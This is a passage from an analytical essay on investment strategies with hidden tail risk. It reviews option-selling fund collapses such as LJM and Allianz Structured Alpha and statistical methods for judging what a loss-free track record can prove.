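A merger arbitrageur buys shares in a company that has agreed to a takeover. Suppose the offer is $50 a share, the shares trade at $49, and they would drop to $35 if the deal collapsed. The arbitrageur stands to gain $1 or lose $14 a share, and needs 93.3% of such deals to succeed to break even. In effect, the arbitrageur has insured the other shareholders against a failed deal.

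Merger deals can collapse together when markets fall. Lo estimated how an index of merger-arbitrage funds moved with the S&P 500 from 1996 to 1999. On average, the funds gained only 0.04% from the market's move when shares rose by 1% but lost 0.27% when shares fell by 1%, which is the same lopsided pattern as a put seller's results.

Holding many such positions gives less protection than it seems to. In a model by Lo, two funds are unrelated except for a shock that hits both in one period out of a thousand. If the variance of the shock is ten times that of each fund's ordinary results, the correlation between the funds is below 0.01 overall but about 0.91 when the shock hits. An investor who relied on the overall correlation would think the two funds were almost perfectly diversified.

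The currency carry trade also earns a steady income in return for bearing the risk of a rare loss. A trader who borrows at 1% and lends in another currency at 5% earns 4% a year while the exchange rate holds, but a 20% fall in that currency cancels five years of income. With positions worth five times the trader's capital, the income is 20% of capital a year, and the same fall wipes out that capital. Burnside and colleagues conclude that the trade's profits are compensation for the risk of a rare event.

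Hedge funds as a group have had similar results. In CFA Institute's *Dumb Alpha* (2016), Joachim Klement simulated selling a put about 1% out of the money each month and keeping the capital in Treasury bills. After a 2% annual charge, the strategy closely followed an index of hedge funds from late 1995 until 2011, when the funds fell behind. Klement chose the strike price to match the index and admits that this was data mining, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

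Prediction markets offer the payoff in its simplest form. A contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who buys at 97 cents gains 3 cents or loses 97, and needs to be right 97% of the time to break even before fees. At 99 cents, the gain is 1 cent and the break-even rate is 99%. A trader who buys only at these prices will have a very high win rate even if every contract is fairly priced.

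The buyer has paid the largest possible loss in advance, so there are no margin calls, and ruin comes from staking too much. Suppose a trader can find 99-cent contracts that pay out 99.5% of the time. A trader who staked the whole balance on 100 of them in a row would still have a 39% chance of losing everything. Spreading the balance over many contracts removes most of that danger if they are independent, but not if they all depend on the same election result.

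## Option-selling funds that collapsed after long winning runs

Like Lo's hypothetical fund, several real funds have sold enough options to leave them exposed to one bad week. Two of them, LJM and Allianz's Structured Alpha, are unusually well documented because lawsuits made internal emails and risk reports public. Outsiders can now compare those records with what investors saw.

### LJM: 80% lost in two trading days

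Anthony Caine founded LJM in about 1998. The firm sold short-dated options on S&P 500 futures, mostly out-of-the-money puts, with some calls. In 2013 it opened the strategy to ordinary investors through a mutual fund, the LJM Preservation and Growth Fund. LJM aimed for returns of 8–12% a year in this fund and 18–24% or more in private versions with less hedging.

Investors in the mutual fund saw fairly smooth growth. SLCG Economic Consulting's *Investors "Strangled" by LJM Preservation and Growth Fund (LJMIX)* shows returns steadier than those of the S&P 500, apart from large losses when shares fell in 2014 and 2015. The worst single-day loss was about 9%. LJM advertised the strategy's strong results in the 2008 crash. According to the *Complaint* (2021) in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) lawsuit against the firm, LJM's assets grew from about $450 million in February 2016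 to $1.3 billion two years later.

On Friday 2 February and Monday 5 February 2018, the S&P 500 fell a little over 6% in total. The VIX, an index of the volatility implied by S&P 500 option prices, rose 177%. At Monday's close, LJM's broker ordered it to liquidate every remaining position to meet margin requirements. The funds lost more than $1 billion, about 80% of their value, and a share in the mutual fund dropped from $10.34 to $1.94.

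A 6% fall in the market would not have been enough on its own to cause the collapse. SLCG Economic Consulting calculated how sudden shocks would have affected the holdings that the mutual fund published for 31 October 2017, when it had $768 million. A 5% fall in the index would have cost about $30 million, or 4% of the fund. A rise in implied volatility from 20% to 40% would have cost $274 million even if the index had not moved, because every option the fund had sold would have become more expensive to buy back. The two shocks together would have cost $378 million, about half the fund.

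LJM's managers set no limit on this exposure. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, brought its own case. Its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2021) quotes the chief portfolio manager, Anish Parvataneni, as testifying that "Time will solve the problem." He and Caine believed that volatility always returns to normal, so any loss from a spike would reverse. They may have been right about volatility, but LJM, like the doubler, could run out of money before its losses reversed, and its broker did not wait for volatility to fall.

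### The 20% worst case

Investors and their advisers kept asking LJM how much they could lose. In an email to the chief risk officer in April 2016, Caine called the straight answers "ugly" and added, "Hell I would run." He asked for something more positive that the sales staff could use, with the risk officer's name attached for credibility.

From June 2016, LJM told investors that the worst one-day loss to expect was about 20% for the mutual fund and 30–35% for the riskier versions. It claimed it had based these figures on past shocks, including the failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008 and the "Flash Crash" of 2010. According to the SEC, the risk officer had instead taken the mutual fund's worst one-day loss so far, about 9%, doubled it and rounded up to 20%. The CFTC gives the same account of the figures for the riskier versions.

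This method uses only the track record, not the positions, so it can't detect a kind of loss that hasn't happened yet. Someone who applied it to fifty straight wins on the bet that gains 1 or loses 150 would conclude that the bet cannot lose.

LJM already had better information from its own software, which ran stress tests on every trading day to estimate what the portfolio would lose in a repeat of eleven historical events. The SEC alleged that on nearly every day from late 2016 to early 2018, these tests showed potential losses above the figures given to investors, and that on many days the losses approached or exceeded 100%. Caine testified that he had never seen the reports, but in an April 2016 email quoted by the CFTC, he told a salesperson, "In extreme cases, theoretically we model to 100% loss."

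A second set of internal reports estimated the effect of a 5% fall in the S&P 500 combined with a 50% rise in implied volatility. Here are its results for the mutual fund, beside the figure that investors received:

| LJM Preservation and Growth Fund | Loss |
|---|---|
| Worst day before February 2018 | about 9% |
| "Worst case" for one day, as told to investors | 20% |
| Internal estimate, average for January 2016 to September 2017 | 17.6% |
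| Internal estimate, start of October 2017 | 18.6% |
| Internal estimate, 31 January 2018 | 61.4% |
| Actual loss, early February 2018 | about 80% |

Even in the earlier period, a moderate shock would have produced most of the supposed worst-case loss. The estimated loss then more than tripled in four months. Markets were very calm in late 2017 and premiums were low, so LJM sold more puts, chose strike prices closer to the market and bought relatively fewer options as protection. In December Caine wrote that he was "a bit scared of the main portfolios." At two meetings in January, Parvataneni said he could reduce the risk, and at the second the risk officer recommended doing so. Caine refused both times, according to the SEC, because closing positions would have meant taking losses and probably reporting a losing quarter. In its newsletters that month, LJM promised clients "consistent risk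 levels".

The case ended on 30 June 2025 with final judgments that the defendants accepted without admitting or denying the allegations. The court ordered Caine and the two LJM companies to give up about $4.6 million including interest, and Parvataneni about $0.7 million (SEC, 2025). Caine also received a $500,000 penalty and a three-year ban from managing other people's investments, and Parvataneni a $200,000 penalty and a one-year ban. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Chicago Commodity Pool Operators, Owner, Former Chief Portfolio Manager* (2025) lists the same amounts. The risk officer, Arjuna Ariathurai, had settled in 2021 for about $247,000 and an industry bar, and could apply to return after three years (SEC, 2021). According to the SEC's complaint, the firms paid Caine more than $15 million in 2017 and 2018, including over $5 million after the collapse.

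### Allianz's Structured Alpha

Structured Alpha was a group of 17 private funds run by Allianz Global Investors US, part of the German insurer Allianz. At their peak the funds held more than $11 billion, much of it from pension funds for teachers, bus drivers and other workers. Each fund tried to match a benchmark, such as the S&P 500, and earn an extra return by trading options. The managers sold puts and calls for income, and promised to protect against a crash by buying other puts with strike prices 10–25% below the market.

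New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority was one of the investors. According to its *Complaint* (2020), its pension and benefit plans first invested in March 2008 and put in nearly $200 million over the years. They added another $42 million in June 2019, when they could judge the managers on more than a decade of results, including the 2008 crash. The investment was worth $330.7 million at the end of 2019 and lost over 97% of its value in the next three months.

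The S&P 500 fell by 13% between 19 and 28 February 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, and the VIX rose from 14 to 40. By 23 March the index had lost another 24%. The authority's fund could not meet its margin calls, and Allianz liquidated it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* puts the loss across all the funds at more than $7 billion, including $3.2 billion of the money investors had originally paid in. The SEC found that certain funds lost more than 90%, as quoted by the law firm Seward & Kissel (2022).

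The authority also accused the managers of adding to their bets as the market fell. By the end of February its fund was down about 22% for the year. The plaintiffs alleged that during that month, at the strike prices they examined, the number of S&P 500 puts the fund had sold, minus those it had bought, rose from 8,400 to 31,636. They believed the managers wanted the higher premiums to win back recent losses, which would mean the fund had begun to behave like a doubling system.

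There is stronger evidence that the protection was missing. In late 2015, puts in the promised range became more expensive, and the lead manager, Gregoire Tournant, complained that his colleagues were spending too much on them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, he told one of them to buy much cheaper puts, and just enough of them to pass a stress test run by the firm's risk department. From February 2018, the strike prices of these puts in one fund were often more than 40% below the market, and at times more than 50%.

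Suppose an index falls from 100 to 75 by the time its options expire. A put with a strike price of 85 then pays 10, while one with a strike price of 60 pays nothing. The fund could count both as crash protection, and the one with the 60 strike would look like good value until a crash came.

The managers hid the change by altering documents by hand. The Department of Justice found that they had doctored more than 75 risk reports, which went to six investors and to consultants who advised about 35 more. The reports came from another Allianz company, whose independence Structured Alpha had advertised. The examples below are from the Department of Justice and the SEC (2022).

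| Figure | Original | Shown to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Projected loss in a market crash | 42.15% | 4.15% |
| Projected loss in a stress test | 30.82% | 15.41% |
| Projected loss in another stress test | 30.95% | 10.95% |
| Actual loss on 24 August 2015 | 18.26% | 9.26% |
| Distance of one protective put below the market | 45.01% | 24.71% |

The first of these changes took one keystroke, deleting the 2 from 42.

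Nobody outside Tournant's group checked whether the protective puts were in the promised range, although he had told an investor in 2014 that Allianz was a "master cop" who watched every position he took. Internal auditors found outdated risk information in the marketing material in 2017, but they left the follow-up review to staff in the same group, whose pay depended on the funds' results. Some employees noticed the altered figures and accepted the explanation that Tournant and a colleague were correcting back-office mistakes. The funds also grew more than $3 billion past a $9 billion limit that the firm had advertised as a way to contain losses.

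Unlike the LJM defendants, Allianz's American unit admitted breaking the law, agreeing in May 2022 to plead guilty to securities fraud. Its settlement with the SEC included a $675 million penalty and about $349 million in returned profits and interest, and the firm and its parent agreed to pay victims more than $5 billion. The guilty plea barred it from advising US registered funds for ten years. The Department of Justice found no evidence that anyone outside the small group running the funds had known of the misconduct before March 2020.

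Tournant pleaded guilty to two counts of investment adviser fraud. His lawyers cited his health and remorse, and the judge spared him prison, according to Cyprus Mail's *Former Allianz employee spared prison time over 7 billion funds collapse* (2024). He received 18 months of home confinement, three years of probation, a $250,000 fine and an order to forfeit $17.6 million. His fellow managers Trevor Taylor and Stephen Bond-Nelson received probation. Taylor forfeited $13.5 million, and Bond-Nelson forfeited $1.6 million and served three months of home confinement. The SEC (2025) obtained final civil judgments on 26 November 2025 against all three managers, who are barred from the industry.

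### Other collapses

Victor Niederhoffer's hedge funds had sold puts on the S&P 500 before the market dropped sharply on 27 October 1997. By that evening the funds could not meet the minimum capital for their margin accounts. Santa-Clara and Saretto reprint Niederhoffer's letter to investors, in which he said the funds' entire equity appeared to be gone. "We took risks," he wrote. "We were successful for a long time." He thought the funds could have avoided liquidation if they had been able to wait one more day. The S&P 500 rose about 5% the next day.

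Integral Investment Management was a Dallas hedge fund run by Conrad Seghers, a former biologist, who boasted in 1998 of "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry". According to a newspaper account quoted by Goetzmann and colleagues, Seghers said he could guarantee profits of 1–2% a month in flat or rising markets, and that the fund could lose money only if the stocks behind its options dropped by more than 30%, a payoff much like that of a sold put. Goetzmann and colleagues think that puts on share indices partly explain the fund's high Sharpe ratio. The Art Institute of Chicago, which had invested in the fund, lost nearly $43 million.

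XIV was an exchange-traded note, a form of debt that trades like a share, issued by Credit Suisse. Its value moved in the opposite direction to VIX futures each day, and it almost tripled in 2017. On 5 February 2018, the day LJM's broker closed its positions, VIX futures roughly doubled and the note lost about 96% of its value. Credit Suisse redeemed it later that month. The formula was public, so anyone could have worked out that a doubling of the futures in a single day would leave almost nothing. The prospectus also gave the note's long-term expected value as zero.

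OptionSellers.com, a Florida firm run by James Cordier, sold commodity options for individual clients. In November 2018 the price of natural gas jumped, and the calls the firm had sold wiped out its clients' accounts. The clients lost about $150 million, and many owed their broker more money. A call seller's loss has no limit, unlike a put seller's, which stops growing when the price reaches zero.

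### What honest returns would also have hidden

The regulators accused LJM of lying about its risk, not its returns. An investor with an accurate daily record would have seen a worst daily loss of about 9%, and no statistical analysis of that record alone could have revealed the 61% estimate in LJM's files. Most of the increase in risk came in the last four months, when the market was too calm for it to cause large losses.

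Investors had asked the right question, and an honest answer would have told them about the stress tests. Many might then have left. Some information about the risk was public. LJM's prospectus warned of potentially unlimited losses, but this standard warning didn't indicate their likely size. An adviser who knew how to price options could have worked out from the fund's public October 2017 holdings that a plausible shock would halve its value.

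Structured Alpha's managers did falsify some returns, but even accurate monthly figures could have hidden the same losses. When Tournant reduced the reported loss on a bad day, he also reduced the reported gains on the days around it to balance the total. Accurate daily figures would have been a serious warning, because they showed an 18% loss on a day when the S&P 500 fell by about 4%.

While markets were calm, no return series, daily or monthly, would have exposed the weaker protection. Buying cheaper puts saves money every month until a crash, so the change made the record look slightly better. An investor would have needed a genuine list of the positions to discover the change.

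Niederhoffer and XIV are useful comparisons because their losses can be explained without fraud. Selling puts produces the same steady gains whether or not the seller is honest, and fraud mainly affects how much investors can learn from other sources.

### How often option sellers fail

These cases are weak evidence of how often option-selling funds fail, because they are famous for having failed. The six failures occurred over 24 years, from 1997 to 2020. If 200 comparable sellers had been in business throughout, the failure rate would be 0.125% a year, and a fund would have about a 1.2% chance of failing within ten years. With only 20 such sellers, the rate would be 1.25% a year and the ten-year chance nearly 12%. The number of sellers is unknown, as is the number of small funds that closed unnoticed.

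Two reports on hedge funds in early 2020 give no separate failure rate for option sellers. Cambridge Associates' *Hedge Fund Update First Quarter 2020* (2020) found few "blow ups" in the quarter when Structured Alpha collapsed. However, The Wealth Advisor's *Hedge fund liquidations surged pandemic rocked markets* reports that closures rose 54% from 198 in the previous quarter. It also names two other firms that had run volatility strategies, Malachite and Parplus. Malachite had offered investors returns like those of US shares with less risk.

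Some option sellers can survive, as Cboe's index of unleveraged put selling has. A failure rate that combined such a seller with LJM would not describe either well.

These failures also come in clusters, which an average annual rate doesn't show. LJM and XIV collapsed on the same day, so an investor who held both to spread the risk would have lost most of the money in each. A count of survivors can also go out of date quickly. In January 2018, the count would have included LJM, which had been in business for some twenty years and had good results from the 2008 crash.

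## Calculating what a record without a large loss can prove

A clean record puts an upper limit on how often a tail loss occurs, but it can't show how large that loss would be. Anyone who also knows the largest possible loss can use that limit to calculate a lower limit on the average result.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tail loss has probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p rises. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would give a clean record a chance of exactly 5%:

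(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If p were any higher, the chance of a clean record of that length would be less than 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients, at a time when surgeons were claiming keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications.

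| Clean trials | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three | Time needed at one trial a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.87% | 5% | 5 years |
| 250 | 1.19% | 1.2% | 21 years |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% | 83 years |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 250 years |

Five clean years therefore don't rule out a tail loss that comes every 21 months on average. Ruling out an event with a monthly chance of one in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean months, or almost 250 years.

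The 95% is how often the method is right across all the records someone might examine. It no longer holds if that person first selects only the records without a large loss, or the best of many.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimistic estimates become even more pessimistic when people combine them. Suppose ten funds each have 60 clean months. Combining their ten limits gives an upper limit of 39% on the chance that at least one fails next month. But the group has also gone 60 months without a failure, so applying the rule directly to the group gives a limit of 4.9%.

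### How many clean trials show a profit

The bet that gains 1 or loses 150 has an average result of 1 − 151p, so it makes money on average only if p is below 1/151, or 0.66%. The upper limit on p drops below that level after 451 clean trials. The corresponding lower limit on the average result is −7.78 after 50 clean trials, −0.80 after 250, and +0.55 after 1,000.

A losing bet will rarely pass a test of 451 trials without a loss, but most good bets will fail it too. A bet with a 99% win rate loses money on average and has a 1.1% chance of passing. With a 99.5% win rate, the bet makes money on average, but its chance of passing is still only 10.4%. An examiner who is willing to accept one loss needs 715 trials.

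For a gain of g and a loss of L, the number of clean trials needed is roughly 3(L + g)/g. Increasing L from 150 to 1,000 would raise this number from 451 to 2,998, and the clean record does not show which value of L is right.

An investor in a fund can usually lose no more than the amount invested. If the fund gains 1% in every clean month, the worst loss is 100 times the usual gain, and it takes 302 clean months, just over 25 years, to show that the average return is positive. The clients of OptionSellers.com could lose more than they invested, and many ended up owing their broker money.

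The first trade of Lo's hypothetical put-selling fund gains $1.06 million, but would lose $12.03 million in a repeat of October 1987. If those were the only two outcomes, 36 quarters without a loss would be enough to show that the trade makes money on average. That is nine years, one year longer than Lo's simulation.

### Why no record is long enough if losses have no limit

The number of trials needed grows with the possible loss, so if the loss has no known limit, no number is enough. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved a general version of this in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Their proof covers every statistical method and every record, with or without a large loss.

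A lower limit on the average is valid at the 95% level if it is at or below the true average at least 95% of the time, whatever strategy produced the data. Bahadur and Savage considered any collection of strategies in which every strategy has a finite average, every number is the average of some strategy, and a random mixture of any two strategies is also in the collection. *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (Jain, Hickernell and colleagues, 2025) lists these conditions. No valid method can give a useful lower limit for such a collection.

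The proof adds to a good strategy a large loss so rare that a short record is unlikely to show it. Strategy A gains 1 on every trial. Strategy B does the same, except that on each trial it has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 million. B's average result is about −99 per trial, yet over 1,000 trials the two strategies produce identical records 99.9% of the time.

A valid method must give a lower limit of −99 or less for B at least 95% of the time. Because the records are nearly always identical, it must do the same for A at least 94.9% of the time. If B's disaster were ten times larger, B's average would fall to about −999 but the chance of seeing the disaster would stay the same, so the limit for A would usually have to be below −999. Repeating the argument with rarer and larger disasters pushes the limit for A below every number. A valid method must therefore give A a lower limit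 of minus infinity at least 95% of the time.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short modern proof along these lines. The result also holds when an examiner watches the trials one by one and decides when to stop. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) gives the corollary that if a method always produces a finite lower limit for even one strategy, there are other strategies for which its limit is almost always wrong.

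The argument requires unlimited losses, but it still holds when gains are capped. A seller of call options can't gain more than the premium but can lose any amount, so a track record can prove that the seller's average result is bad but never that it is good.

*Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) points out that getting round the theorem requires some known limit, but this can be a limit on the variance, for example, rather than a maximum loss. A variance limit doesn't help much with a clean record, because most of the variance comes from a rare disaster that the record doesn't contain. The limit has to come from outside the results, such as from a contract, a list of positions or the amount of money at stake.

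### What a known maximum loss makes possible

Once there is a maximum loss, several statistical methods work for any pattern of results between the worst and the best. The first step is to rescale the results so that the worst possible is 0 and the best is 1. For the bet with a loss of 150, each trial without the loss then counts as 1, and an average of zero becomes 150/151.

The oldest of the three methods compared here comes from Wassily Hoeffding. If Y is the average of n rescaled results, the true average is, with 95% confidence, at least

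Y − √(ln 20 / 2n).

The margin depends only on the number of trials, so results that never vary get the same margin as results that swing between the extremes.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, improved on this by using the variance of the sample, s². In the one-sided form given by *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the lower limit is

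Y − √(2s² ln 40 / n) − 7 ln 40 / (3(n − 1)).

On a record of identical wins, s² is zero, so the middle term is also zero. The last term allows for a sample variance that is too low, which is the danger with a record that has no large loss. This term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much faster than Hoeffding's 1/√n.

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) tests each possible average m by imagining a gambler who bets against it. The gambler starts with $1 and places bets that would be fair if m were the true average. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty, for the same reason that a gambler with s units reaches M with probability s/M. If the gambler reaches $20, the method excludes m as implausible.

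After each result Y, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(Y − m), where λ is the size of the bet and can be at most 1/m. On a clean trial, the largest bet multiplies the money by 1/m. After n clean trials, the gambler has reached $20 for every m up to 0.05^(1/n), the same limit as in the exact calculation for two outcomes. The largest bet is itself a hidden-tail strategy, since it wins on every clean trial and loses everything on the first full loss. A gambler who bets half as much survives a full loss but needs about twice as many clean trials to reach $20.

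| Method | Clean trials needed to show a positive average |
|---|---|
| Exact limit for two known outcomes | 451 |
| Betting, largest possible stakes | 451 |
| Betting, half stakes | 901 |
| Empirical Bernstein (Maurer and Pontil) | 1,301 |
| Hoeffding | 34,153 |

No valid method can pass every clean record of 450 trials, because a bet with an average of exactly zero produces such a record 5.03% of the time. For records with more variety, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found in simulations that their betting intervals were much narrower than older intervals. Jain and colleagues also found that betting intervals were usually narrower than the newest empirical Bernstein intervals. Betting may not be the best method, though. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) proves that a different method, the Gaffke interval, is as narrow as possible in large samples by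 three separate criteria.

Betting also lets an examiner check the record each month and stop at any point, because the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 covers every possible stopping time. With the other two formulas, the examiner must fix the number of trials in advance.

### Why the usual standard error fails

The usual margin of error for an average is based on the standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the results. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors either side of the average. On 50 identical gains of 1, the standard deviation is zero, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. For the losing bet with a 99% win rate, the true average is −0.51 and the true standard error over 50 trials is 2.1. That bet has a 60.5% chance of producing 50 straight wins, so the 95% interval misses the true average at least 60.5% of the time.

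Textbooks justify the standard error by its behaviour in large samples, but the rarer the loss, the larger the sample must be. For example, a bet that loses 99,999 with a probability of one in 100,000, and otherwise gains 1, has an expected gain of zero. But 99% of records of 1,000 trials contain no loss. In those records every result is a gain of 1, so the estimated standard error is zero, which would imply that the average gain is certainly 1.

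Real funds' returns vary from month to month, so their standard errors aren't zero, but in a record without a large loss those errors reflect only the variation between ordinary months. Empirical Bernstein intervals include the extra term because the sample variance can be far below the true variance.

### Minimum track record length

In finance, people usually ask whether a fund's Sharpe ratio is high enough, for long enough, to be more than luck. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, turned this into a minimum track record length, the number of periods needed to conclude that the true ratio exceeds a chosen benchmark:

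1 + [1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²] × (Z/(SR − SR*))².

SR is the observed Sharpe ratio per period, SR* is the benchmark, and Z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The skewness, γ₃, is negative when the extreme results are mostly losses. The kurtosis, γ₄, is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme results are more common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis make the observed ratio less reliable, so a longer record is needed.

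*The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59, or 0.458 a month. If the returns were normally distributed, then by the formula, 16 months would be enough to show that the true ratio is above zero. But they have a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2, which raises the requirement to 35 months, so the fund's two-year record is too short.

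The correction is useful when the record contains some bad months, but a clean record gives wrong values for both figures the formula depends on. Suppose a fund's return in ordinary months is normally distributed, with an average of 1% and a standard deviation of 1%, and each month it also has a 1% chance of losing everything. Including that chance, its average monthly return is slightly negative.

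| | True value | Typical clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | −0.01% | 1% |
| Monthly Sharpe ratio | about zero | 1 |
| Skewness | −9.7 | 0 |
| Kurtosis | 96 | 3 |

If we use the clean figures and ignore interest, the formula requires only six months to show a Sharpe ratio above zero. The fund has a 94% chance of avoiding the loss for that long. The fund is not profitable, so no record should be long enough to prove that it is. The calculation based on the maximum loss required 302 clean months for a fund that gains 1% a month.

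A short record can understate a strategy's negative skewness even after a large loss has occurred. With one large loss in 60 months, the measured skewness can't fall below −7.6, however large the loss.

*Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) still uses the formula as one of the checks that a trading strategy must pass, and notes that its correction doesn't cover returns that depend on earlier returns. López de Prado's earlier slides argued that the correction remains valid for such returns. In *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) derived a new formula for returns that are both non-normal and correlated over time, which they described as a long-standing open problem. For such returns, the required record length given by the older formula is probably too short, and the new formula still takes its inputs from the record.

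### When 120 months count as one observation

The rule of three requires independent trials with the same risk. For 120 such months without a large loss, the 95% upper limit on the tail probability is 2.5% a month. But if tail losses happen only in market crises and the whole record comes from one calm spell, the 120 months count as only one observation. With n = 1, the limit is 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

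Tail losses can also be much harder to notice when they cluster, even if they are just as frequent overall. Suppose 1% of all months bring a tail loss. If the losses are independent, a fund has a 30% chance of going 120 months without one. If they come in crises of ten bad months in a row, with a new crisis starting in one month out of 1,000, the chance is about 88%.

Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective sample size, the number of independent results that would be equally informative. When estimating an average from n results, the effective size is about n(1 − r)/(1 + r) if successive results have correlation r and the correlation fades geometrically as results get further apart. With a correlation of 0.5, 120 months are as informative as 40 independent ones. Overlapping periods automatically create correlation, as *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*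 (2026) notes for forecasts that look several steps ahead. A manager who reports the past year's return at the end of every month has 109 figures after ten years, but they cover only ten separate years.

This correction can miss the dependence that matters most, because ordinary monthly returns may be uncorrelated even though the large losses all come in the same crisis, much as Lo's two funds appeared unrelated until a shock hit both. Resampling methods have the same limitation. The stationary bootstrap, described in *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026), preserves short-term dependence by building artificial histories from random-length blocks of the real one, but it can't add a crash to a history that has none.

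Betting intervals require the expected result of the next trial to be the same whatever has already happened, though the trials need not be independent. This condition fails if the strategy makes money in calm markets and loses money in turbulent ones.

The risk can also change because the manager changes positions. LJM took much more risk in its last four months than it had before, so counting every month since 1998 would have given a far too low limit.

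No general formula converts months of returns into independent observations. A cautious examiner can instead count the separate periods of market stress in which the strategy held positions similar to its current ones. A fund started after the last crisis may have had no such periods, however many months it has gone without a large loss.

### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian analysis combines the record with a prior, which is a statement of what the examiner believed about the tail probability beforehand. The usual choice is a Beta(a, b) distribution, which is equivalent to having already seen a losses in a + b trials. After n clean trials, the estimated probability of a loss on the next one is

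a/(a + b + n).

Unlike an upper limit, this single probability can go straight into an expected value. Its weakness is that after a clean record the answer depends heavily on a. Here are the results for 60 clean trials of the bet that gains 1 or loses 150:

| Prior | Estimated chance of a loss | Expected result per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all probabilities equally likely | 1.61% | −1.44 |
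| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | 0.82% | −0.24 |
| Beta(1, 99), like one loss in 100 earlier trials | 0.63% | +0.06 |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99), also averaging 1% | 0.016% | +0.98 |

Two examiners could both start with an estimate of 1%, see the same 60 trials, and end with estimates that differ by a factor of 38. The last prior puts most of its weight on probabilities very close to zero and a little on very high ones. The clean record rules out the high values, so the estimate falls sharply.

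Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) studied this sensitivity in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. After 20 trials without an event, priors that statisticians regard as neutral can give a 95% upper limit on the event's probability anywhere from nearly zero to 13.3%. They conclude that such priors aren't neutral in this situation and that examiners should use what they know.

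In one example, 167 patients received a new contrast agent for X-rays and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. An older agent was known to cause them in 0.15% of patients, and using a prior centred on that figure lowers the limit to 0.11%.

They also show that caution can backfire. One of the three had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive for a metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate, and 5.3% using their Bayesian estimate of that rate. Similarly, overstating the chance of a crash is cautious when an investor is deciding whether to sell puts, but can lead to overpaying when buying them.

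Their advice is sound when there is a good comparison, as there was for the contrast agent. It is harder to follow for option-selling funds, because nobody knows how many comparable funds have existed. An examiner can at least report the answer under several defensible priors. If the answers differ on whether the strategy makes money, the record hasn't settled the question.

The table also uses a fixed loss of 150. If the size of the loss is uncertain, the examiner needs a second prior for it. No number of clean trials will change that prior unless the size is related to how often losses occur.

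## Allowing for selection among many candidates

An investor usually compares many funds before choosing one, and a developer may train dozens of policies and keep the one with the best test results. Choosing the candidate with the highest average favours hidden-tail strategies, even if every average is unbiased (right on average over many repetitions of the test).

This happens because the results are skewed. For the bet that gains 1 or loses 150, 60.5% of 50-trial records contain no loss, and these overstate the true average by 1.51. The other records understate it by at least as much, and the errors cancel out across all records. But someone who picks the highest average will almost never pick one of the low records, so the overstatement remains.

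### One hundred strategies, ten with a hidden tail

Suppose 90 sound strategies have normally distributed results with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Ten others are copies of the bet that wins 1 or loses 150. An examiner runs all of them for 50 trials and picks the one with the highest average.

A hidden-tail strategy with a clean record scores exactly 1. A sound strategy has about a one in 4,900 chance of beating that, because it must finish more than 3.54 standard errors above its true average. The chance that none of the 90 sound strategies does so is 98.2%. If tail losses are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten hidden-tail strategies has a clean record is 1 − 0.395^10, or 99.99%. The top scorer is therefore a hidden-tail strategy about 98% of the time.

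If all ten hidden-tail strategies would fail in the same event, such as a market crash, either all ten have clean records or none do. The top scorer is then a hidden-tail strategy 0.605 × 0.982 = 59% of the time. A single hidden-tail strategy among 99 sound ones would also come top 59% of the time.

An examiner who ignored all 5,000 results and picked a strategy at random would expect to earn 0.40 per trial. Picking the top scorer instead would bring an expected loss of 0.49 if tail losses are independent, or 0.10 if they are shared.

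### Longer records, more candidates and repeated rounds

A longer test can make the choice worse before it makes it better. The table gives the chance that a hidden-tail strategy comes top.

| Trials per strategy | Independent tail losses | One shared event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 32% | 26% |
| 50 | 98% | 59% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 250 | 57% | 8% |
| 500 | 33% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.3% |

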